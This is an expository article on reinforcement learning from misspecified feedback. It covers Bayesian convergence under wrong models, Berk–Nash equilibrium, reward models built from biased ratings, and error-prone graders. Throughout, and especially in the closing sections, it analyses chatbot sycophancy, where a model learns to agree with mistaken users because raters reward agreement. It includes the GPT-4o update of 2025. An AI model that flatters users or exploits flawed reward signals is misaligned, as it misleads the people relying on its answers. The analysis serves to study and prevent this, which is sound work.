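# Reinforcement learning when the learner misreads its reward signal

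## Rewards, feedback and the learner's model of feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards more often. Textbooks take the reward as given. In practice somebody has to produce it, and the system's builders can rarely measure what they want directly, so they use a stand-in such as a user's rating, a comparison between two answers, the output of a test program, or a demonstration by an expert. The learner then needs a rule for inferring what is worth doing from the stand-in. If that rule is wrong, the learner can learn the wrong thing even from feedback transmitted without error. Economists have studied the same problem in people and firms since the 1970s. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners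 with Misspecified Models*, give as one example a firm that estimates demand for its product without accounting for its competitors' prices.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Whenever a user clicks the thumb, the training program counts the answer as good and makes similar answers more likely. Users click on good answers, but they also click when the chatbot agrees with them, somewhat more often than the quality of the answer warrants. A user who has a date wrong may reward an answer that repeats the mistake and ignore one that corrects it. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which likely contributed to the flattery that followed, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).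 The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

The true reward in this case is how good the answer is for the user. The feedback process is whatever produces the click, here a person with opinions, moods and limited patience. The feedback model is the assumption about how clicks depend on the true reward, which may be written as a formula or implicit in the training code. Here the assumption is that a thumbs-up means a good answer. The clicks are recorded accurately, but the feedback model is mistaken because it leaves out the effect of agreement on clicks. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the point even to rewards that a designer writes by hand, treating the stated reward as only evidence about the intended one.

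### Basic terms

The agent, or learner, is the system that chooses actions, such as which answer to give. Its policy is its rule for choosing them, which can involve chance. In a bandit, the simplest setting (named after slot machines), the agent repeatedly picks from the same set of actions, and each pick yields a reward without affecting what comes next. In a Markov decision process, each action moves the agent from its current state to another with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *h* steps away multiplied by γ to the power *h*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81.

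Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the truly best action. If correcting a mistaken user is worth 0.7 per conversation and agreeing is worth 0.5, a chatbot that always agrees has a regret of 200 after 1,000 such conversations.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a hypothesis is true. The posterior is the belief after seeing the data, found by multiplying the prior belief by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose good answers get a thumbs-up 80% of the time and poor ones 40%, and an answer is equally likely to be good or poor before any feedback. After one thumbs-up, the odds that the answer is good are 80 to 40, so the probability rises from 50% to 67%. This result depends on the 80% and 40% being accurate. If poor answers that agree with the user also get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, a thumbs-up on an answer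 that agrees with the user carries no information about its quality, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If *p* is the real distribution and *q* is the model's, it is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over data drawn from *p*, and it is zero only if the two are equal. When users click on 60% of answers and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is about 0.02. The best-fitting parameter of a wrong model is the one that minimizes the divergence. Esponda and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the beliefs of a Bayesian learner with a wrong model tend to settle on this parameter.

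### Two formulas for human choice

Most feedback models of human judgement start from the idea that people usually choose the better option and err less often as the difference grows. The Boltzmann choice rule turns this into a formula. When a person picks from a set of options, the probability of picking option *c* is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where *r* is the reward, the sum runs over all the options, and β is a consistency parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option becomes a certainty. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the best one 67% of the time.

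Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the exponential rule results if people perceive each reward with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and then choose the option that looks best. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule differently, as the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one with the fewest added assumptions) for someone who on average settles for an option within some margin of the best. Neither derivation is evidence that people actually behave this way.

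For two options the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice when the data are comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Here *s* is a score that already includes β, and the log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27. The natural logarithm of those odds is about 1, so A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

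The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The parameter β raises a similar problem because it appears only multiplied by the reward. Careful raters who see a small difference produce the same data as careless raters who see a large one. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, nobody can estimate β without a reward function known in advance to calibrate against.

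### Noise, bias and misspecification

We return to the mistaken user and assume that correcting them has a true reward of 0.7 and agreeing with them has a true reward of 0.5. The learner observes the true reward plus an error, tries both actions equally often, and ranks them by their average observed reward. We also assume that the random part of the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, five times the difference between the two true rewards. The table gives the probability that the learner ranks agreeing above correcting.

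| Error in the feedback | Long-run average, correcting / agreeing | 10 ratings each | 100 each | 1,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero on average | 0.7 / 0.5 | 33% | 8% | below 0.001% |
| +0.3 for both actions | 1.0 / 0.8 | 33% | 8% | below 0.001% |
| +0.3 for agreeing only | 0.7 / 0.8 | 59% | 76% | 99% |

Noise is error that averages to zero for every action. It makes early rankings unreliable, but its effect shrinks as the learner collects more ratings. Doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples the number of ratings needed to reach the same confidence, but the learner still reaches the right answer.

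Bias is error that does not average to zero. An equal bias on both actions leaves the gap at 0.2 and the ranking unchanged. An unequal bias reverses the ranking if it favors the worse action by more than the true gap, and more data then makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. An extra 0.1 for agreeing is less than the gap, so it would only have slowed the learner down. Outside the bandit setting, even an equal bias can matter, because an error of −0.1 on every step gives an agent that can end the episode a reason to stop early. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game prematurely to avoid negative rewards.

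Both kinds of bias occur in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), in which Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model at Meta to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the team repeated the positive examples until they made up 10% of the training data. If the repetition ignores the messages' content, it multiplies the odds of a heart by roughly 110 for every message and keeps their ranking the same. But users also seldom give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, and the trained model sometimes scored valid refusals down, an error that affects one kind of action. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely reduced this error, and the team relied on a separate safety reward to limit it.

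How strongly raters favour agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to score how far each response validated the user in three collections of human comparisons. They calculated a margin, which is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating response minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of users, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website voted, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Some of this preference is justified, since agreeing is the better answer when the user is right, and for valid factual claims the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and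 Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so a correction for agreement based on either of these two collections would be badly wrong for the other.

Asking more raters reduces noise but not a bias they share, so agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this to quality control: shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and a check that looks for disagreement will then miss the error they share.

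A feedback model is misspecified when none of the possibilities it allows matches the process that produces the data. Misspecification is therefore a property of the model, unlike noise and bias, which are properties of the feedback process. Preference cycles are a clear example, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists them among the known violations of the Bradley–Terry assumption. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. To match these preferences, the model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so checking the predictions against the data would reveal the error.

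A bias can do damage without leaving any such trace. Suppose a correcting answer is truly better than an agreeing one by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but raters add a bonus of 1 for agreement. They will prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A model that is free to give each answer any score will reproduce the 62% exactly by scoring the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. The model is well-specified by the criterion of Shapira and colleagues, because some set of scores matches the raters' preferences. The error arises only when someone treats the score as a measure of quality, and further comparisons from the same raters cannot reveal it because the model already fits their preferences.

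What counts as bias also depends on the standard. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the preferences of human raters and those of the language models that stand in for them. This definition works for someone who wants to replace human raters cheaply. However, it would treat an AI judge that shared the human preference for agreement as unbiased, and one that judged only quality as biased.

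### Where a feedback model enters a learning system

The most transparent way to include a feedback model is to write down an explicit likelihood. Jeon and colleagues do this for robots. The designer states which options the person had, assumes the person chose among them according to a Boltzmann distribution, and multiplies the prior over reward functions by the probability of what the person did. This method handles comparisons easily, and it also handles signals that nobody meant as ratings. A person who switches the robot off could have done nothing, so the choice is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. Critics can inspect the assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false. For instance, the set of options is often unstated, and the designer may guess it wrongly. In the chatbot case, a designer could let the probability of a thumbs-up depend on agreement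 as well as quality. The designer could not tell from the ratings alone how much each contributed to a score, and so would also need some answers whose quality experts had checked independently.

Far more often, the feedback model is part of a loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The main example is reward learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score, is fitted by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to stop it drifting too far. Minimising the reward model's loss is the same as maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so choosing the loss also means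 choosing a model of how raters behave. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) remarks that the field has relied on this idealised annotator widely and to some extent unconsciously.

Some loss functions have built-in assumptions about how people value answers, which their users may not realise. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proved that this is true of two popular ones, DPO (which trains a language model on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model) and PPO-Clip (a standard reinforcement learning loss). Both assume that people value an answer relative to a reference point, much as prospect theory in psychology describes people valuing gains and losses of money. They also ran a simplified, offline version of PPO that replaced learned rewards with +1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B.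 They conclude that a loss with suitable built-in assumptions can make up for very crude rewards, which seems fair, although the signs of those rewards still came from preference data.

The remaining practice is to treat the observed reward as the true reward. This also implies a feedback model, in which the reward channel, the step that turns the true reward into the observed one, adds at most noise and a harmless constant. Training on automatically graded answers works this way. The language model writes several answers to a problem, a program such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker marks each one right or wrong, and an update makes the answers with high marks more likely. This requires no model of human choice, but the result depends on how often the grader errs and on which answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a checker systematically rewards bad answers, its designers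 specified it badly, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may accurately summarise what the raters preferred.

Preference training first uses the Bradley–Terry loss to interpret the comparisons and fit a reward model, then takes that model's score at face value during reinforcement learning. With the 62% preference above, the reward model fits the raters without error, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to agree with a user who is wrong.

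## What a wrong model concludes from fixed data

Learning from a fixed archive of ratings is the simplest case to analyse because the learner's actions don't affect the data. When its actions do affect what it observes, the best-fitting conclusion can change with its policy. Statisticians showed decades ago that as such an archive grows, a learner with a wrong model usually converges on the best-fitting parameter and becomes certain of it. The harm depends on how far the best fit is from the truth, and on whether the parameter means what the learner takes it to mean.

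### Convergence to the best fit

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a Bayesian posterior ends up with all its weight on a set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong it contains the best-fitting value, or several values if they fit equally well.

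White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. With a wrong model, this estimate also converges to a well-defined limit, but the limit may not be the quantity the investigator wanted to know. A reward model trained on comparisons is a maximum likelihood estimate.

Both results rest on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent observations approaches its expected value. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version of the argument. Take two candidate values, θ₁ and θ₂, and write D(θ) for the KL divergence between the real data and the model's predictions under θ. Each new observation changes the log-odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that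 the two values gave it. On average over the real data, this change equals D(θ₂) − D(θ₁). After *n* observations, then, roughly,

odds of θ₁ against θ₂ = prior odds × exp(n · (D(θ₂) − D(θ₁))).

If θ₁ fits better, the exponent grows in proportion to *n*, so with enough data θ₁ is favoured whatever the prior odds. The rest of the proof extends this from two values to all of them at once. It assumes a closed and bounded range of parameters, predictions that vary smoothly enough across that range, and a prior that gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the best fit. Belief in parameter values clearly worse than the best fit then shrinks exponentially with *n*.

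The argument never requires D(θ₁) to be small. A value that predicts the data badly will still win if the alternatives are worse.

### A rater who errs more often than the model allows

A company tests a rater on questions whose answers it already knows, and the rater gets 30% of them wrong. The learner's model has one parameter, the rater's error rate, which its designers restricted to between 0 and 10% because they assumed no paid rater would do worse. The divergence falls steadily as the assumed error rate rises towards 30%, so the best value the model allows is 10%, where the divergence is 0.154, compared with 0.324 at 5%. After 100 questions with 30 errors, the odds of 10% against 5% have grown by a factor of about 24 million.

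If the learner starts with a uniform prior and sees 300 errors in 1,000 questions, 95% of its belief lies between 9.87% and 10%. A learner that allowed any error rate would have put 95% of its belief between about 27% and 33%. The wrong model's interval is therefore about 40 times narrower, yet far below the true rate. Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the values the model allows, and here all of them are too low, so belief concentrates at the top of the range.

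The mistake affects everything the learner later infers from this kind of rater. Suppose good and bad answers are equally likely beforehand, and three such raters, whose errors are independent, all call an answer good. With the assumed error rate of 10%, the odds that the answer is good are 9³, or 729 to 1. With the real rate of 30%, they are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1. The learner therefore assigns a probability of 99.9% when it should assign 93%.

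Belief need not settle if two values fit the data equally badly. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a version of Berk's own example, in which a coin is fair but the learner allows only two possibilities, 25% heads or 75% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk with no drift, which wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty of one value and near-certainty of the other. An ordinary run of 55 heads in 100 tosses is enough to move even odds to 59,049 to 1. Before the first toss, the learner is certain that its beliefs will settle, because they would if either of its hypotheses were true.

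Even with a single best fit, the learner's stated uncertainty can be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that the posterior approaches a bell curve with the right centre but, in general, the wrong width. In one of their examples, a learner estimates an average and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, the learner still finds the right average, but its 95% interval is three times too narrow and contains that average only 49% of the time. More data do not help, because both the correct interval and the learner's shrink at the same rate. The theorem assumes that the best fit lies inside the allowed range, so it does not cover the rater above, whose best fit is at the edge. There, the learner's interval shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

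### A grader whose errors do not show

Comparing the rater model's predictions with the data would at least reveal that the model is wrong. At its best setting, it predicts about 100 errors in 1,000 questions, give or take about 9, whereas the rater made 300. But Bayesian updating does not include this comparison, and Esponda and Pouzo point out that the learners in their framework never consider that their model might be wrong.

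Now take a program that grades a language model's answers. It passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the right ones, and the language model's true accuracy is 20%. The pass rate is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42.

A learner that trusts the grader concludes that accuracy is 42%. After 10,000 answers the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy lies about 45 standard errors away. Yet the learner has made no statistical mistake about the passes. The pass rate is 42%, the standard error correctly describes the uncertainty about it, and the KL divergence at the best fit is zero. In White's terms, the estimate has a well-defined limit that is not the quantity of interest.

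Very different situations would have produced the same record of passes and failures:

| True accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 42% |

If the grades are independent, all three rows assign the same probability to any given sequence of grades. A learner that considered all three rows would therefore keep its initial relative beliefs about them, however many grades it collected. A learner that considers only the first row assumes that row is correct.

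Formal tests of the model do not reveal the error either. White based several tests on the fact that, in a correct model, the curvature of the log-likelihood and the variance of its slope must agree, since both measure how much information an observation carries. For the grader's marks, both are about 4.1 because a single pass rate describes the marks perfectly. These tests find nothing wrong, and they are right about how well the model predicts passes.

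As with the raters who favoured agreement, the error can be detected only with a different kind of data. If an expert checked 100 of the answers, about 20 would turn out to be right, and the chance of a count that low would be only about three in a million if accuracy were really 42%. Grading every answer twice might also work. If the grader makes fresh random errors each time, 37% of the answers will get contradictory marks, which a perfect grader would never give. If the grader is a program that repeats its mistakes exactly, the two sets of marks will match and the second will add nothing. Correcting the estimate, as opposed to detecting the error, requires knowing the grader's error rates.

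Whether the fit reveals a misreading therefore depends on the data as well as the mistake. The company could see the rater's errors because it already knew the answers to its test questions. On questions with unknown answers, the data would have shown only the proportion of answers the rater marked good, and a mistaken assumption of a 10% error rate could have gone unnoticed.

### When belief does not find the best fit

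Large, flexible models can violate the conditions of Berk's theorem. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theorem to models with infinitely many parameters, under extra conditions on the model's complexity and the prior. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows by simulation that belief can stay far from the best fit for a long time in an ordinary regression problem.

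The learner had to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. It averaged the predictions of 51 models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The first model used no inputs, the second used the first input, the third used the first two, and so on up to 50. Only the first four inputs mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance at every data point. In one condition this was true, and the variance was 1/40. In the other, each point had an even chance of being exact, with all the inputs and the outcome equal to zero, or having noise with a variance of 1/20, which kept the average variance at 1/40. An archive of ratings might look a little like the second condition if blank answers always scored exactly zero and all other answers received noisy scores.

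The exact points lie where the true formula puts them, and the four-input model with the right weights is still the best available by both KL divergence and squared error. The learner did very well when the noise assumption held, but when the assumption failed, it shifted its belief to models with many irrelevant inputs, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. In a longer report under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the running average of its squared error was about three times the best attainable until around the 100th data point. The learner recovered, but much later with 100 inputs to choose from than with 50. The extra inputs made almost no difference when the models were correct.

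Averaging explains this, because a mixture of several models can make predictions that none of them could make alone. At the exact points all the inputs are zero, so the weights on them have no effect, and the mixture gives a narrow prediction close to the right value. At other points different possible weights give different predictions, so the mixture's prediction is wider. The mixture therefore behaves as if the noise were uneven, which every single model rules out. Bayesian updating favours models that give the data a higher probability, and when a prediction is centred exactly on the outcome, halving its standard deviation adds 0.69 to the log-probability. This gain is available at half of the data points and makes up for bad predictions elsewhere. Squared error depends only on the centre of the prediction, which was wrong away from zero.

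Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture gives the data a higher total probability than the best single distribution in the model does. If the model and prior are right, a large lead should almost never occur, because the chance that the mixture beats the true parameter by *K* units of log-probability is at most exp(−K). In the run they plotted, the mixture's lead after about 90 points had a probability below exp(−30) under that assumption, or about one in ten trillion. So this misreading does have a detectable sign, although an odd one, which is that the predictions score too well. The experimenters could easily measure the lead because they had designed the simulation and knew the best single distribution, but a learner would have to estimate it.

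This failure cannot occur when every mixture of distributions in the model also belongs to the model. The rater's error rates have this property, since an even mixture of 4% and 8% predicts the same as 6%. Bell curves of equal width do not, because a mixture of two of them can have two peaks. Gaps of this kind also slow learning in much simpler cases. In the 2014 report, a learner considers only two success rates, 20% and 80%, when the real rate is 60%. The better choice is 80%, but after 50 observations the learner still fails to favour it about one time in ten. This would almost never happen if the real rate were 80%. With very many candidates, the chance that some bad one fits the data well by luck is much greater.

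The evidence that a learner's beliefs can stay wrong forever is weaker than the word "inconsistency" in the title suggests. The learner eventually recovered in the simulations, which used finitely many models, so the claim that it would fail permanently with infinitely many inputs is an extrapolation. An earlier proof by Grünwald and Langford for a more artificial classification problem gives that claim some support. Grünwald and van Ommen also admit that they chose their data to cause trouble. The effect was smaller when the exact points had a little scatter, and one commonly recommended prior avoided it until more than half the points were exact. But a preliminary report by De Heide found the same overfitting in daily temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London. Giving the observations less weight in Bayes' rule substantially improved predictions in both the simulations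 and the real data.

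## When the learner's own actions supply the evidence

The archive of ratings in the last section stayed the same whatever the learner concluded from it, but most reinforcement learners collect their own data. Their beliefs determine which actions they take, their actions determine what feedback they get, and the feedback changes their beliefs. This loop does little harm if the learner has a correct model and keeps trying every action. When the model is wrong, the parameters that fit best can differ from one action to another, so the learner's conclusion depends partly on which actions it has taken.

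Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the loop with a person who overrates her own ability. Her output is her ability plus her effort, multiplied by a rate of return that she is trying to learn, plus some noise. Suppose the true return is 1 and her ability is 1, but she is certain her ability is 2. An effort of *a* costs her *a*²/2, so her best choice is an effort equal to the return. She starts with an effort of 1 and produces 2 on average. If her ability were 2, she would produce three times the return, so she concludes that the return is only 0.67 and cuts her effort to match. Her average output falls to 1.67, her estimate of the return falls to 0.63, and she cuts her effort again. The adjustments get smaller, and her effort and her estimate both settle at 0.618.

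If she had learned only from a fixed archive of her first months, she would have settled on 0.67, so her response to the error makes it worse. At the end she expects to produce 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which equals her average output, so she will never discover the mistake from more data at this effort. Such beliefs are self-confirming, meaning that they lead to actions whose results support them. She earns about 1.43 per period after costs, but she could earn 1.5.

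### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Her adjustments end at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014; journal version 2016). The name combines Berk's theorem about wrong models with the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which each player's behaviour is optimal given what the others do.

To check whether a policy σ is an equilibrium, suppose that the learner follows it for a long time, so that action *a* makes up a share σ(*a*) of the data. Write D(θ, *a*) for the KL divergence between the real feedback to action *a* and the feedback that the model predicts under θ. The best-fitting parameters are then the ones that minimise

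Σ σ(a) · D(θ, a),

where the sum runs over all the actions. The policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief gives weight only to these parameters and makes every action in the policy optimal. The weights σ(*a*) are the only change from learning with fixed data. An action that the learner never takes has a weight of zero, and the model can be as wrong about it as it likes without any loss of fit.

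Economists had already studied self-confirming equilibrium, in which people may be wrong about the results of actions they never take but are right about everything they observe. A Berk–Nash equilibrium also allows the learner to be wrong about what it regularly observes, if no parameter value in its model can fit those observations.

If the learner's actions settle down, they settle on an equilibrium. The proof extends Berk's argument. Once the learner takes the same action nearly all the time, nearly all the evidence comes from that action, and belief concentrates on the parameters that best fit its feedback. Since the learner keeps choosing the action under these beliefs, the action must be optimal under at least one of them. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* includes a proof of a weaker converse, that learners can converge to a given equilibrium if the model meets an extra condition and the learners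 make mistakes that gradually die out.

The learner's actions may never settle. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist chooses between a price of 2 and a price of 10. Actual sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only slopes that are too flat. After a long run at the low price, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100. The monopolist raises the price and sells almost nothing, and if the price stays high for long enough, the data make the low price look better. These beliefs are self-defeating, since acting on them produces evidence against them. The only equilibrium is a mixture with the high price in one period out of 36, where the best-fitting line predicts a revenue of about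 67 from either price. The mixture describes how often each price appears in the long run, and the monopolist never deliberately randomises.

Esponda and Pouzo show that more patience does not help the learner escape by experimenting once the frequencies of its actions have settled, provided that all the best-fitting parameters make the same predictions about the actions in use. A patient learner values information that will be useful later, but in this case it expects its next observation to leave its belief unchanged, so it sees no benefit in experimenting. A wrong model can also make the learner confident in a prediction about an action it has never tried, so it has no reason to check.

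Esponda and Pouzo later developed a looser concept, Berk–Nash rationalizability, which covers learners that never settle. Its elimination procedure starts with all the actions and finds, for every mixture of them, the beliefs that best fit the resulting data. It discards any action that is optimal under none of these beliefs, then repeats with the remaining actions until there is nothing more to discard.

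Suppose a chatbot can write short, medium or long answers, and its model has one parameter, the share of users who like detail. Short answers are optimal if this share is below 50%, medium answers if it is between 50% and 80%, and long answers if it is higher. Suppose also that the best-fitting share is 30% when the chatbot writes only short answers, 45% when it writes only medium ones and 70% when it writes only long ones, with mixtures in between. No mixture can produce a belief above 70%, which rules out long answers. Without them, no mixture can produce a belief above 45%, which rules out medium answers too, so the chatbot must end up writing short ones. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem behind this method, which is that a learner can keep returning only to actions that survive the elimination. The theorem applies to Bayesian learners whose beliefs concentrate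 on the best fit to all their past actions.

### Which equilibria can last

Some equilibria can never be the limit of learning. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that every limit of learning is a "uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium". Roughly, an equilibrium is uniform if its action is optimal whichever of the equally well-fitting models the learner comes to believe, counting models that predict the same feedback to that action as one.

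Berk's coin shows why this matters. Suppose the learner, whose belief swings forever between 25% and 75% heads, bets on each toss and wins 1 if it is right. Always betting on heads is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because 75% heads fits as well as anything else in the model and makes the bet optimal. But the learner won't bet on heads forever, because its belief will eventually swing to 25% and it will switch to tails. Now suppose the learner can also decline to bet and receive a sure 0.8. It never expects more than 0.75 from either bet, so declining is optimal under every belief it can hold, and always declining is a uniform equilibrium.

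*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* narrows the possible limits further for models with a continuous range of parameters, showing that the action must be optimal under a belief confined to a particular subset of the best fits.

Esponda and colleagues tracked the frequency of each action over time. They proved that belief stays close to the best fit for the frequencies so far, even if these never settle. The frequencies therefore tend to move towards whichever action is optimal under the current best fit. An equilibrium is attracting if this movement leads back to it from all nearby frequencies, and repelling if it leads away. The frequencies converge to a repelling equilibrium with probability zero. If an action remains the only optimal one after small changes in the frequencies, learning reaches it with positive probability from at least some initial beliefs.

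### Policies that also change the situation

So far the learner has faced the same decision every time. In a Markov decision process, the learner's policy determines how often it takes each action and in which states. Esponda and Pouzo extended their equilibrium to this setting in 2021. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) gives a version for finitely many states and actions, which weights each state-action pair by the long-run share of time the policy spends there. Zhu and Han prove that an equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, every policy eventually visits every state and the predictions vary continuously with the parameters.

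Their agent knows its reward function and is wrong only about how states follow one another. Their framework can still describe misread feedback if the feedback is part of the state. Suppose a chatbot meets users who are either trusting or sceptical, and earns a reward of 1 for each conversation with a trusting user. After the chatbot agrees with a trusting user, the next conversation is with a trusting user 60% of the time, and after it agrees with a sceptical one, 10% of the time. The chatbot knows both figures. After a correction the true figures are 90% and 30%, but the chatbot assumes that they are the same number θ, whoever it corrects. It then has at least three equilibria:

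| Policy | Best-fitting θ | Conversations with trusting users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct everyone | 75% | 75% |
| Correct sceptical users only | 30% | 43% |
| Agree with everyone | any value | 20% |

In the second row, the chatbot learns from sceptical users that corrections succeed 30% of the time. It assumes the same rate for trusting users, for whom agreeing seems twice as good, so it never finds out that corrections succeed with them 90% of the time. The third row depends on an untested belief that θ is below 10%.

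How well the model fits doesn't show which policy is best. A chatbot that corrects everyone expects 75% for both kinds of user, when the true figures are 90% and 30%. Under the second policy, the chatbot's predictions about the actions it takes are all exactly right, but it earns much less.

Calculating such equilibria is harder than checking them, because a small change in belief can completely change the best policy. Zhu and Han add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, so that its policy changes gradually with its beliefs.

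### Approval as a trade-off

Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their learner either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects them, and tries to maximize approval. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The learner estimates only one number, θ, because it assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ. This model is wrong whenever p_S and p_H do not add up to one.

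Each observation counts for one side or the other. An approved agreement and a disapproved correction both have probability θ under the model, while a disapproved agreement and an approved correction have probability 1 − θ. If a fraction *f* of the observations are of the first kind, the average log-likelihood is *f* log θ + (1 − *f*) log(1 − θ). Its slope is zero where *f*/θ = (1 − *f*)/(1 − θ), that is, at θ = *f*. With π(S) and π(H) for the shares of agreeing and honest answers, the best fit is therefore

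θ* = π(S)·p_S + π(H)·(1 − p_H).

The learner agrees if θ* is above one half and corrects the user if it is below. Since θ* is a weighted average of p_S and 1 − p_H, the outcome depends on whether each approval rate is above or below one half. This gives four regions, and the table has an example of each.

| Approval of agreeing / correcting | θ* if it always agrees | θ* if it always corrects | Stable action | Action with more approval |
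| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 40% | 0.7 | 0.6 | agreeing | agreeing |
| 30% / 80% | 0.3 | 0.2 | correcting | correcting |
| 60% / 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | either one | correcting |
| 20% / 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | neither | correcting |

In the first two rows, the wrong model doesn't make the learner worse at pursuing its own goal. The learner in the first row ends up agreeing with mistaken users because they reward agreement, and a learner with a perfect model of approval would do the same.

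In the third row honesty wins more approval, but agreeing can also be stable. A learner that always agrees sees an approval rate of 60% and infers that honesty would get 40%. The boundary lies where θ* equals one half:

π(S) = (p_H − 0.5) / (p_S + p_H − 1) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

If the learner has agreed in 80% of its answers, θ* is 0.52 and it continues to agree. At 70%, θ* is 0.48 and it starts to correct. A mixture of exactly 75% is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Whether the learner ends up agreeing or correcting can depend on its first few ratings, and the next section covers this selection by chance. A learner stuck on agreeing loses 0.2 in approval per answer, or 200 over 1,000 answers.

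While the learner still gives some honest answers, the error is easy to find by tabulating the ratings by type of answer. At 80% agreement, its model predicts that 48% of corrections will win approval, but about 80% of the corrections in its records did. Once the learner has stopped making corrections, θ = 0.6 fits all new data perfectly.

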